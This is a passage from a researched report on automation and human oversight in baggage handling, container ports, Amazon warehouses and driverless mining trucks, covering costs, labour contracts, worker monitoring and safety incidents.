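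Loaders also make mistakes that somebody else has to find. In the 2013 incident that Airbus describes, the crew of an A321 heard loud noises from the hold during approach and landing. A container had been sliding about because nobody had properly locked its latches, which were manual even though the rollers were powered. Airbus recommended a latch design with a yellow indicator that shows when it is not fully locked, which makes the check easier. Time pressure discourages checking, because a manager is much more likely to notice a late departure than an unchecked latch. AuYeung reports that Boeing's planning figure for turning round an older 737 is about 35 minutes.

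By the four-part test, loaders oversee the hold, but they mostly just finish the sorting system's work. Their only check on that system is whether a bag has reached the right aircraft.

### How an automated container terminal works

Ports have automated much more of the movement of containers between ship and truck. Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993, and the most advanced terminals now need hardly any drivers.

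When a ship arrives, dockworkers called lashers go aboard and release the containers on deck. A quay crane then lifts each container ashore. At Maasvlakte II, a Rotterdam terminal that opened in 2015, the crane operators sit in a control room and work from camera images. The crane moves by itself for much of each trip, and the operator guides it when it picks up or sets down a container. On the quay, workers remove the locking devices from the container's bottom corners. A driverless carrier takes the container to the storage yard along a route chosen by the terminal's software, and an automated stacking crane puts it in its slot. When a truck comes for the container, the stacking crane fetches it. A remote operator often guides the last few metres, because the truck may be slightly out of position and its driver may be nearby. Loading a ship reverses the sequence.

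The locking devices are twistlocks, steel fittings that go between the corners of two stacked containers and hold them together when part of the fitting turns. Many lock themselves when the upper container lands, but a lasher has to release them with a long pole before the crane can lift that container off. Lashers also run steel rods diagonally from the ship's structure to the corners of the lower containers and tighten the rods so the stack doesn't collapse when the ship rolls. Containers below deck usually sit in vertical guides and need no rods.

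Machines can already do part of this work. Some twistlocks release without a lasher when the crane lifts the container, and a terminal at Qingdao in China has used robots to remove twistlocks on the quay. Fitting the rods is much harder to automate. A machine would have to work on narrow walkways aboard ships of many different designs, with securing gear that belongs to the ship and may be rusty or bent. No terminal appears to fit rods by machine routinely, even where dockworkers earn high wages, so the obstacle is probably capability rather than cost.

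### Whether automated terminals are cheaper

The evidence for automating the rest is weaker than the number of driverless machines might suggest. *Container Port Automation* (2021), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. In a 2018 McKinsey survey of the industry, operating costs at automated ports had fallen by 15% to 35%, but productivity, which owners had hoped would rise, had also fallen, by 7% to 15%. When a container is out of place, an experienced driver can improvise, while an automated system may stop until someone intervenes.

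*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the ten largest US container ports all used some automation. The people the office consulted reported mixed effects. Ports may still have good reasons to automate, since stacking cranes can pack containers closely on expensive land and fewer workers on foot or in vehicles means fewer people in danger. But a terminal has to recover a large investment first, and if ships wait longer at the quay, the delays may cancel out the savings on wages.

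Two studies from 2022 reached different conclusions about how automation affected jobs at the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, in a study commissioned by the West Coast employers' association, found that dockworkers' paid hours had risen by 31.5% at the two terminals they examined, compared with 13.9% at nearby conventional terminals. The Economic Roundtable, in a report with union backing, estimated that automation had removed 572 full-time jobs a year there in 2020 and 2021. Both can be right because the automated terminals handled more cargo, which took more hours in total, even though each container needed less work than it would have at a conventional terminal. The employers' figure doesn't show how many hours the same cargo would have needed at conventional terminals.

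### The East and Gulf Coast contract

At ports from Maine to Texas, a labour contract limits what employers can automate, even where automation would save them money. The 2018 contract with the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union, prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. It also required employers to agree staffing with the union before introducing partly automated equipment. In June 2024 the union broke off talks on a new contract, saying that a terminal operator was using an automated gate at Mobile, Alabama, to process trucks without union labour.

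About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike on 1 October 2024. They returned after three days, when employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, but the two sides left automation for later. They reached an agreement on it in January 2025, and union members ratified the contract the following month. The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps the ban on full automation but lets employers introduce partly automated equipment if they protect jobs, reportedly by adding at least one union worker for each new partly automated crane.

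The West Coast dockworkers' union, by contrast, accepted automation in a 2008 contract. Employers at Los Angeles and Long Beach then brought in driverless carriers and automated stacking cranes, but only at a few terminals. The eastern contract is therefore probably keeping some drivers in jobs that employers would otherwise automate, while many others would keep theirs anyway because automation doesn't pay. Lashers still work at the automated western terminals, so the eastern ban is not what keeps lashers on the ships.

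If pay rises by 62% and machines cost the same, some that were too expensive in 2024 will be worth buying by 2030, and employers will have more reason to ask for a looser rule.

### Lashers and remote crane operators

A lasher sees the containers at close range and can spot faults that the terminal's software may not detect, such as a cracked corner, a missing twistlock or a loose rod. Lashers can stop the crane above them by radio or hand signal, and they have a strong reason to, since they work beneath its load. Their daily work keeps them in practice. The ship's timetable puts them under pressure, because lashing is one of the last jobs before departure. The ship's officers are supposed to check the lashers' work.

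Lashers know much less about whether the software has put the right container in the right place. A stack is safe only if its containers weigh roughly what the loading plan assumes, and nobody can tell a container's weight by looking at it. After the hull of the container ship *MSC Napoli* broke in the English Channel in 2007, investigators checked about 660 containers from its deck. Roughly a fifth differed from their declared weight by more than three tonnes. Lashers could have secured all of these containers correctly without discovering the problem. Since 2016, shippers have had to provide a verified weight.

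Remote quay crane operators have a better claim to oversee automation, because they take part in every lift and can stop the crane at once. In a control room, they lose the sounds and vibration of the crane and the wide view from its cab, but they gain camera angles that no cab could offer. A dirty lens or a delayed image can hide a person on deck. Guiding each lift keeps their skills fresh, but those skills will fade if the crane also takes over the pick-up and landing. Terminals usually measure cranes by moves per hour, which gives operators a reason to continue a lift that looks slightly wrong.

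Operators of automated yard cranes have a narrower job. One person may cover several cranes and see a camera image only when a crane needs help, for example because a truck has parked badly. Like the letter clerk, the operator handles exceptions. The operator can refuse an unsafe move and usually has an emergency stop. But if the software records a container in the wrong slot and no crane triggers an alert, the operator has no reason to look there. The mistake may surface only when a crane returns for the container and a different one is there.

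## Picking and exception handling in warehouses

Ports can automate much of their work because containers have the same corner fittings in the same places. An online retailer has to handle goods of many shapes, one at a time. A single Amazon warehouse can stock more than a million different products, according to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025), a paper by the company's robotics engineers. Amazon has automated most of the carrying in its newer buildings, but people still do most of the work of putting products on shelves and taking them off.

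By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand of them were arms that can grasp a product or a parcel. Most of the others move things around. Scott Dresser, the company's vice-president for robotics, gave those figures in an interview covered by the Chinese business site Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

### An order's route through the building

Goods arrive in plastic crates called totes. In a step called stowing, a worker puts each item into a pod, a fabric bookcase with compartments about a foot square, and the software records which compartment holds it. Items go into the pods almost at random, so that several workstations are less likely to need the same pod at the same time.

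When a customer orders an item, a low robot drives under the shelving pod that holds it, lifts the pod and carries it to a workstation. A picker standing there takes the item named on a screen, scans it and drops it into a tote, which travels to a packing station. Amazon acquired this method in 2012, when it bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for about $775 million. Before that, pickers walked between the shelves.

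*Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) describes what happens to packed orders at a warehouse near Nashville. An arm called Robin uses suction to lift one parcel at a time from a pile and set it on a small mobile robot, which carries it towards the exit docks. Other robots move whole carts of parcels, and people then load the trucks.

Amazon doesn't publish its reasons for leaving each step to people, so the last column of this table is inference.

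| Step | Who or what does it | Why people remain |
|---|---|---|
| Checking incoming goods | People | Mostly capability, since damage takes many forms |
| Stowing | Mostly people, some robots | Capability, and increasingly cost |
| Carrying pods | Robots | People only clear breakdowns |
| Picking | Mostly people, some robots | Capability, and increasingly cost |
| Packing | People and machines | Probably cost, since machines already pack some orders |
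| Sorting parcels | Mostly robots in newer buildings | People deal with failures |
| Loading trucks | Mostly people | Probably both cost and capability |

The warehouse that Amazon opened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024 uses eight robot systems, but people still pick items for orders. One of the systems, Sequoia, stores goods in containers and brings them to pickers at a height between mid-thigh and mid-chest, so the pickers no longer have to crouch or climb. After a picker has taken what an order needs, a robotic arm called Sparrow moves the leftover stock into fuller containers.

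Amazon says robots help complete 75% of customer orders. An order counts towards that figure even if the robot only carried a shelf to a person who picked and packed everything by hand.

### Why crowded shelves defeated robots

In 2015 Amazon held a contest for robots that could pick products from a warehouse shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of the 26 teams. A person takes five to ten seconds to pick an item. The best robot picked about 30 items an hour and got roughly one in six wrong, even though the contest's shelves were much emptier than real ones. That robot would not have been worth using at any price, so the limit on automated picking was capability rather than cost.

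Real pods are harder for robots. Each compartment holds up to ten or so unrelated items, which hide one another and shift when touched. Elastic bands across the front stop things falling out while the pod moves, but they block a robot's hand and make its camera images harder to interpret. New products arrive constantly, and the warehouse's records of their size and weight are only approximate. A person works by feel, holding the band aside with one hand and sliding the item in with the other.

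Most industrial arms are built to avoid touching anything except the object they are handling, which is impossible in a full compartment. According to The Robot Report, Aaron Parness, who leads the Amazon team behind the newest arms, told a conference audience that manipulation was "still a very unsolved challenge", even though other robots could do backflips.

Parcels are easier because each one arrives in packaging with a label. Robin robots were sorting several million packages a day when *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) described how their software chooses which parcel to lift. The engineers trained a model on past attempts to predict which grip would work. In a test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model succeeded 93.7% of the time, against 92.3% for the best handwritten rule. At several million parcels a day,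 that difference prevents tens of thousands of failed picks.

### What Vulcan can do

In May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a pair of machines, one for stowing and one for picking. Both work mainly on the top and bottom rows of the pods, which people can reach only by climbing a stepladder or crouching. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item it stocks, at speeds comparable to its employees'.

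One device on the stowing machine hooks the elastic bands aside. A second holds the new item between two paddles with small conveyor belts on their inner faces, pushes a thin metal plank into the compartment to make room, and runs the belts to feed the item in. Force sensors measure how hard the plank is pressing, which shows how much space it has made.

Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 of a robot's attempts in a working warehouse, and people checked the outcome of every one. About 86% succeeded. In another 9%, the robot kept hold of the item and could try again later, so the only loss was time. The remaining 5% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when it could use space that was already free, but 67% when it had to push other items aside.

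In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. The design target was to stow 80% of items at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day. One robot station passed that speed in a later test, averaging 326 an hour with improved software.

Picking is harder to judge because the success rate depends on what one counts. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a picking robot, and BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* reports the results of a trial at one warehouse. Between January and March 2025, the robot received 6,561 requests that software had already screened as suitable. It tried to pull out the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, which is 91% of the attempts but only 71% of the requests. In most of the unfilled requests, the robot did not try because it could not identify the item or find a safe way to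 grip it.

Refusing a risky pick is sensible, but a person still has to fill the order. The software sends the request to a manual station, and a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod there. Huxiu notes that these extra trips can add to congestion on the floor. A robot that fails on a quarter of its requests saves less than three quarters of the labour, because the failures also slow work elsewhere.

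Sparrow handles loose products too, and Amazon says the arm can manage more than 200 million different ones. That figure is the number of products the arm can attempt, not a measure of how often it succeeds. Outside Amazon, robots have begun sorting returned clothes in Germany and Poland, according to *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026). The robot maker's chief executive calls this the hardest job of its kind in fashion logistics.

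Accounts of another Amazon system, Blue Jay, conflict because some are out of date. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's website in October 2025, announced it as a system that coordinates several arms, and Inside Retail's *From simulation to reality* described tests in South Carolina. On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note to its announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep the underlying technology. Amazon gave no reason in the note, so Blue Jay is not good evidence that either cost or capability was the obstacle.

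Amazon is still buying robotic arms and expected to more than double their number during 2026. Dresser expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027. Cost is replacing capability as the limit on automating stowing and picking for items that Vulcan can handle, but capability is still the limit for other items.

### Whether the arms pay

Amazon does not publish what a Vulcan station costs, but results from the stowing trial can be used to estimate roughly what it could be worth. One worker checks incoming items and feeds three robot stations. If all three run at their average speed, that worker supplies about 670 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person stowing by hand. If an hour of labour costs Amazon $30 including benefits, labour costs about 12 cents an item by hand and 4.5 cents with the robots, a saving of nearly 8 cents.

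A station that ran 20 hours a day all year would stow about 1.6 million items, so it would at least break even if its other costs stayed below roughly $130,000 a year. Those costs include the machine, its maintenance, the people who pick up what it drops, and damage to items. The robots damaged 244 items in 100,000 attempts. If a damaged item costs $15 on average, damage costs nearly 4 cents per attempt, or about half of the saving. People damage items too, so the added cost of using robots is smaller than that, but the estimate helps explain why Hudson and colleagues say that damage can make the system commercially unviable.

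The best-known evidence of Amazon's own expectations comes from internal documents that the New York Times described in October 2025. According to the summary in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025), automation would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. Avoided hires were forecast to exceed 600,000 by 2033 as sales grew, and the robotics team's eventual goal was to automate 75% of operations. The hiring figures refer to jobs Amazon would not create rather than dismissals of current workers.

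Thirty cents is a lot compared with the labour cost of any single step. At $30 an hour, it buys 36 seconds of work, more than twice as long as an average stow takes. The planned saving must therefore come from several steps together, or partly from something other than wages. This fits Gans and Goldfarb's argument that automation may pay only when a firm automates a group of tasks at once.

Amazon has tried this in Shreveport. According to the documents reported by the Times, the warehouse needed about a quarter fewer workers in its first year than it would have without the automation, and the reduction would approach half as more robots arrived. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. Its public target for Shreveport was a 25% improvement in the cost of serving customers at peak periods. Amazon also says the building needs 30% more maintenance and engineering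 staff than an older one. Both staffing claims can be true because technicians are a small part of the workforce.

Amazon told the Times that the documents reflected one team's view and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, had earlier asked Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might need fewer as Vulcan took on more work. Brady said it would need 1,000 or more, because robots would bring more orders and therefore more errors for people to fix. That could happen at a busy site, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan that counts avoided hires as the benefit, unless the growth in orders creates more work than the robots save.

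Barchart's *Amazon robot can feel what it touches* quotes Parness as saying, "I don't believe in 100% automation." The high cost of automating the last few per cent is a good reason for his view, but he doesn't say here how many people will remain in warehouses.

### Kroger closes automated warehouses

The American supermarket chain Kroger went further than Amazon in one respect, then retreated. In 2018 it agreed to work with Ocado, a British company that designs automated grocery warehouses, and they planned as many as 20. Robots drive across the top of a large grid, lift crates of groceries out of the stacks below, and deliver them for picking. People, or in some cases robot arms, then pick the items for each order.

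Kroger had opened eight automated warehouses by November 2025, when it said it would close three, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, in January 2026. It expected charges of about $2.6 billion, mostly from writing down investments it had already made. The charges therefore mainly reflect how much Kroger had overestimated the value of the automation, rather than the cost of closing the warehouses. Kroger later agreed to pay Ocado $350 million in compensation for the closures and for cancelling another warehouse in North Carolina.

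The machines worked but handled too few orders. An automated grocery warehouse is expensive however little it sells, and Ocado's fees depended partly on installed capacity, not only on sales. Kroger said its automated sites did better where many customers lived close together. Florida was particularly hard because Kroger had almost no shops there, so it had to attract nearly every customer from scratch and drive long distances to reach them.

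Kroger turned to its existing shops, where employees or gig workers from companies such as Instacart walk the aisles and pick each order by hand. This takes more labour per order but needs little new investment, and the shops are nearer to customers, so deliveries can arrive sooner. The company expected the changes to improve its online profits by about $400 million in 2026.

At Denver's airport, United went back to manual work after years of trouble with the machinery. Kroger is a clearer example of automation stopping because of cost, since the same equipment remained worthwhile at busier sites. A person picking in a shop also sees more than a picker at a grid, because they handle the whole order and can notice mouldy strawberries or a substitute that makes no sense. Kroger regained that check while trying to save money, and would probably lose it again if order volumes rose enough to make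 the equipment worthwhile.

### Floor monitors, problem solvers and remote helpers

The robots have created jobs for people who keep them running. A floor monitor goes into the fenced area where the pods move and retrieves fallen products or broken-down robots. On Del Rey's tour in 2024, a worker used a joystick to drive one of the mobile robots after it malfunctioned. Another robot system was down when the visitors arrived, and they had to wait while staff repaired it.

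Floor monitors can stop the robots. Before anyone walks onto the floor, staff must close off part of it to robots. BTW Media cites a 2019 project by MIT and Amazon Robotics which found that the closed area may have to be much larger than the obstruction, blocking busy routes and leaving pickers idle. Every stop is costly and visible to managers, so a monitor who suspects a minor fault has a reason to leave it for later.

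A problem solver deals with mismatches between the stock and the records. If the software lists a blue mug in a compartment where the picker finds a green one, the problem solver has to work out which record is wrong and where the blue mug went. This is closer to verification than most exception handling is, but the problem solver learns of an error only after a picker notices something wrong.

Some firms employ remote workers to help picking robots choose a grip. When the software's confidence is low, it sends a camera image to a worker, who marks the item or the best place to hold it. The robot then makes the pick, and engineers can use the answer to train the software. Kindred, a Canadian company, used remote operators this way for robots that sorted clothes in Gap's warehouses. Plus One Robotics, a Texas firm, says one person can supervise up to 50 robots.

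One worker can supervise 50 robots only if the robots rarely need help. Suppose each robot makes 600 picks an hour and each request for help takes the worker six seconds. Fifty robots make 30,000 picks an hour, and the worker can answer at most 600 requests, so the robots must complete at least 98% of picks alone. If they needed help as often as Vulcan refused a pick in its trial, about one time in five, the same worker could support only five robots.

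At one to 50, the worker would also have no time to look at anything else. Remote helpers get a still image or a short video of one difficult pick. They can refuse the pick, but like the letter clerk they never see errors the machine fails to flag, such as an arm lifting two items stuck together and recording one. On test images that Amazon released, a basic detection model found only 34% of such double picks, even when set to allow false alarms on 5% of good picks. Newer software may do better, but nobody asks remote helpers to look for the double picks it misses.

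The worker who feeds Vulcan's stowing stations sees every item before it enters the system and can hold back anything damaged, out of date or unsuitable, such as a bottle of liquid. At 670 items an hour, though, the worker has a little over five seconds for each one, including the time to pick it up and put it down. The check also comes before the robot touches the item, so it cannot catch the robot's mistakes. During the trial, people labelled the outcomes of all 100,000 attempts, which did catch them. Amazon needed those labels to develop the machine, but it has much less reason to pay for them once the machine works.

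Ordinary pickers meet some conditions of the oversight test. They see the product itself, scan it, and can report that it is missing or broken. Picking all day keeps them in practice. But they know almost nothing about how the software allocates orders or routes the robots, and they usually cannot do more than stop work at their own station. They most often fail the requirement to be free from pressure.

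### Software that supervises the pickers

When Kiva robots ended the walking, which Del Rey puts at 10 to 20 miles a day, Amazon expected workers to pick more items an hour. The news organisation Reveal reported in 2020 that targets had risen from about 100 items an hour in older warehouses to as many as 400 in robotic ones. Pickers also have less control over their pace, because they can no longer slow down while walking between shelves. At a station, the next pod is already waiting, and the scanner records the time of every pick.

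Software can use those records to evaluate the worker. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each person's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, and that it did not dismiss anyone without first offering training. Supervisors may not have had time to use that authority.

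France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023 over similar monitoring. Among the measures it objected to, one flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because rushing leads to mistakes, and another recorded breaks in scanning of ten minutes or more. Amazon disputed the findings and said such systems are standard in the industry and help ensure safety and quality.

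This reverses the usual direction of oversight. The software monitors the worker continuously, keeps a complete record and can trigger a penalty, while the worker sees only a small part of what the software does. The monitoring can also discourage workers from reporting faults. Reporting a wrong item or a torn package takes time, and unless the system allows for that time, a careful worker looks less productive than one who ignores the problem. Since 2022, California has required employers to tell warehouse workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety rules. The law does not specifically protect time spent questioning the software.

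### Injuries and better jobs

Amazon argues that robots make the work safer. Part of this is easy to believe, since workers no longer have to climb stepladders for items Vulcan handles and do a good deal less bending with Sequoia. The company says injury rates at its robotic warehouses were 8.5% lower in 2023 than at its other warehouses. It also reports that its overall recordable injury rate fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025, and the rate of injuries that caused people to miss work fell by 70%.

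Critics object to the pace of work in robotic warehouses. Reveal's 2020 investigation found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was more than 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses. Amazon rejected the comparison, saying it recorded injuries more thoroughly than other companies. In 2024, a Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders reported on an internal Amazon study that linked back injuries to how many times workers repeated movements when picking from robotic shelves. The study put the upper limit at 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift. Amazon said the committee had misinterpreted the study and that the proposed change to the work had proved ineffective.

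People in Vulcan's trial stowed 243 items an hour, so ordinary speeds are in the range that worried Amazon's own researchers. This does not show that people were exceeding a safe limit, because stowing is a different task from picking and breaks would lower the total for a shift.

Neither side's comparison is conclusive. Robotic warehouses tend to be newer than others, and they differ in what they stock and how they are managed. The two comparisons also cover different years, so both could be accurate if Amazon has improved its robotic sites since 2019. A fair test would measure injuries and the pace of work for the same tasks before and after the robots arrived. In December 2024 Amazon settled with the US workplace safety regulator in an agreement covering ten sites. The settlement called for measures such as adjustable workstations and job rotation, which suggests that robots had not removed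 the physical strain.

The new technical jobs pay better than picking, and Amazon runs an apprenticeship with 2,000 hours of on-the-job training. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) describes workers at the company's warehouse in Tracy, California, moving into such roles alongside hundreds of robots. But one technician can look after many machines, so most pickers cannot expect to become technicians at the same site. A senior manager at Tracy replied "Who knows?" when asked whether robots might eventually replace the warehouse's jobs, including his own.

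## Driverless trucks in open-pit mines

Driverless trucks have already replaced truck drivers at some mines. The Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia finished converting all 78 of its haul trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. Haul trucks, the largest of which carry more than 300 tonnes, take rock from the pit to a crusher or a waste dump and return empty, day and night. These trucks repeat the same routes on private land, where the mine controls access to the roads, so the work suits automation much better than ordinary driving does.

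By 2025 more than 3,800 driverless haul trucks were working at surface mines worldwide, with China first and Australia second.

### How the trucks find their way

A worker called a builder maintains a digital map of the mine's roads, loading areas and dumps. The pit changes shape as excavators dig, so the builder must keep redrawing parts of the map. Dispatch software uses the map to assign each truck to an excavator and then to a dump. The excavator's operator marks where the truck should stop, fills it and sends it off.

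A driverless truck tracks its position by satellite. Software reserves a stretch of road ahead of the truck as it drives. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) calls this stretch the truck's permission line. If another vehicle enters it, the truck brakes. Vehicles with drivers carry a transmitter that reports their position and a screen that shows the driverless trucks and their permission lines. The software also places a virtual safety bubble around each vehicle with a driver, and the trucks must stay out of it. Each truck uses laser scanners and radar to look for obstacles that aren't on the map, such as a fallen boulder. A truck stops if it loses contact with the wireless network.

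The trucks drive themselves only inside a restricted area. *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, NSW Resources' guideline for mines in New South Wales, uses the international standard's term for this area, "autonomous operating zone". A vehicle without tracking equipment needs an escort to enter. A controller in a control room watches the fleet, handles requests to enter the zone, slows or redirects trucks, and deals with any truck that stops and cannot continue by itself.

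### Who still works in the pit

As with Amazon's warehouses, the reasons in the last column are inferred.

| Work | Who does it | Why people remain |
|---|---|---|
| Loading trucks | Excavator operators | Mostly capability, since the rock varies and ore must stay separate from waste |
| Watering roads to keep down dust | Mostly drivers | Mostly cost, since each mine has only a few water carts |
| Grading roads | Mostly drivers | Capability and cost |
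| Bulldozing | Drivers, or one remote operator for several machines | Cost for repetitive pushing, capability for other work |
| Blasting | Licensed crews | Rules and capability |
| Repairs | Maintenance workers | Capability |
| Supervising the trucks | Controllers and builders | Capability, since the trucks can't resolve every stoppage or update their own map |

Some of these jobs are less secure than they look. *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, lists water carts, bulldozers, loaders and explosives-loading units among the equipment that mines can automate. A mine may have dozens of haul trucks but only two or three graders, so it would spread the cost of automating graders over fewer machines.

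Western Australia does not require haul trucks to have drivers. The state's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), calls automation a commercial decision, though the company must show the regulator that it can manage the risks. If a large, well-organised pit still employs truck drivers, the reason is therefore probably cost.

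### When the trucks pay for themselves

A truck that runs all year needs a driver for up to 8,760 hours. Someone on 12-hour shifts works about 2,000 hours a year after rest periods and leave, so each truck needs about 4.4 drivers. Roy Hill's 78 trucks would need about 340. Roy Hill is in the Pilbara, a remote iron ore region where many mines also have to fly their workers in and house them.

The trucks also work longer hours because they don't stop for meals or shift changes. Rio Tinto, one of the largest mining companies in the Pilbara, estimated that each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per tonne. These are the company's own figures, and its driverless trucks may have worked at the mines that suited them best.

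Equipment costs are harder to find. In 2019 BHP, another large mining company, was considering automating about 500 trucks in Australia at a reported cost of just under $800 million, or about $1.6 million a truck. Spread over eight years, that comes to $200,000 a truck each year. The table adds $100,000 a year for software and upkeep, and a shared annual cost for the wireless network, control room and specialist staff. It uses a driver cost of $150,000 a year in Australia, including travel and housing, and $20,000 in a low-wage country. All the costs except BHP's figure are illustrative.

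| Yearly cost | Australian mine | Low-wage mine, same equipment | Low-wage mine, cheap equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, per truck | $660,000 | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Automation, per truck | $300,000 | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Saving per truck | $360,000 | None | $48,000 |
| Shared costs | $6 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| Trucks needed to break even | 17 | Never breaks even | 21 |

If the extra working hours were worth another $200,000 a truck, the Australian mine would break even at 11 trucks. If it had only four years left to recover the cost of conversion, it would need 38 trucks to break even, not counting the value of the extra hours. Mining Magazine also links the large savings to a long mine life or a rich deposit. Small mines and mines near closure are therefore likely to keep their drivers longest.

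### Why smaller trucks become more attractive

Mining companies bought ever larger trucks partly because each truck needs one driver, whatever its size. If a driver costs $75 an hour and a truck delivers two loads in that time, the driver adds 12.5 cents to the cost of each tonne on a 300-tonne truck and 37.5 cents on a 100-tonne truck. Removing the driver therefore saves three times as much per tonne on the smaller truck.

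With smaller trucks, each breakdown also removes less of the fleet's capacity, and manufacturers can use parts from ordinary heavy trucks. Roads can be narrower too. Western Australia's 2026 traffic code recommends that a two-way main haul road be 3.5 times as wide as the largest truck that regularly uses it, so reducing that truck's width from 9 metres to 6 reduces the recommended road width from 31.5 metres to 21. In a deep pit, a narrower ramp can greatly reduce the waste rock a company has to dig out.

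But three small trucks need three sets of sensors, and at $300,000 a year for each set, much of the old extra cost of using small trucks remains. Small trucks also create more traffic. If a mine replaced 25 large trucks with 75 small ones, it would need three times as many controllers, or each controller would have to watch three times as many trucks. A company that chose small trucks to save money would be tempted to give each controller more trucks to watch.

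### China's driverless fleets

Automation first spread where labour was expensive. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues counted 183 automated fleets of mining equipment up to 2022, including drills and underground loaders. Australia had 44% of them and Canada 16%, while low-wage countries such as Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo had very few. According to Lund's *What happens to work when mining technology becomes autonomous?*, the first commercial system for haul trucks started operating in 2008 at the Gaby mine in Chile.

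China doesn't fit that pattern, since its truck drivers earn much less than Australia's. In 2022 Australia had 706 of the world's 1,070 driverless haul trucks, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a forecast of just over 1,800 worldwide by the end of 2025. Evans gives a total more than twice as high. The two counts may use different definitions, but China's growth probably explains much of the gap.

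Chinese mines often use smaller and cheaper trucks than those in the Pilbara, and local suppliers compete to automate them. In 2025, the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia began using 100 electric trucks that have no driver's cab and carry about 90 tonnes each. The table's last column shows how cheap equipment can make automation worthwhile even where wages are low. The Chinese government also encourages mines to automate to keep workers out of danger, so cost is only part of the explanation. But China's experience suggests that low wages won't reliably protect drivers' jobs at large mines in other countries if those mines can buy the same equipment.

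### Watching the Pilbara from Perth

Rio Tinto supervises its Pilbara trucks, trains and drills from a centre near Perth airport, more than 1,500 km from the mines. More than 90% of the trucks are driverless. Controllers follow them on screens and can order a truck to stop, but they are too far away to see for themselves whether a road is wet.

Each controller watches about 25 trucks on average, according to a controller quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, and works alongside a builder. At that ratio, Roy Hill would need four controllers and four builders at any moment, or about 35 people to cover a year's shifts, in place of 340 drivers. Other machines need closer attention. At a mine in Queensland, one person supervises up to four semi-automatic bulldozers. Crews at Northparkes, an underground mine in New South Wales, found that one operator could control four loaders, but three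 was better because four was too tiring.

People inside the restricted zone can also stop the trucks. Depending on the system, they use an emergency button in their vehicle or a portable radio device, which halts either nearby trucks or the whole fleet. Someone on the ground beside a truck can shut it down with a switch. The driver of a light vehicle can electronically lock an area to keep trucks out. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) found that trucks entered areas where drivers had forgotten to set the lock or had not pressed the button properly.

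Workers on the ground sometimes catch mistakes that the control system cannot. In May 2018, somebody entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill at an open pit in Western Australia, and the drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. It was still inside the boundary entered in the software. Workers saw it coming up behind a drill with an operator aboard and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away.

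Stopping a truck takes longer, because it is heavier and faster. On a flat road, the 2026 traffic code's formula for stopping distance in metres is:

distance = t × V / 3.6 + V² / (254 × f)

Here t is the delay in seconds before the brakes take hold, V is the speed in km/h, and f is the grip of the road, typically 0.47 in good conditions. At 40 km/h with a two-second delay, the truck travels 22 metres before it starts to slow and another 13 while braking. If a wet surface halves the grip, the total rises from about 36 metres to 49, so an emergency stop helps only if the person using it recognises the danger early.

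Under Western Australia's 2015 code, a company must report a moving truck that doesn't stop when the control room tells it to, but need not report one that fails to start. The code also calls for emergency procedures that can isolate all or part of the zone and shut down the equipment. But it does not cover remote operations centres, so it sets no limit on how many trucks a controller in Perth may watch. The state's chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the regulator was reviewing the code to take account of new laws and technology, but the traffic code of August 2026 still refers mines to the 2015 version.

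### A collision on the night shift

One night in August 2014, a driverless truck at a mine in Western Australia collided with a water cart with a driver aboard. The state regulator, WorkSafe WA, described the accident in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop so it could back in under an excavator's bucket. The water cart was coming the other way.

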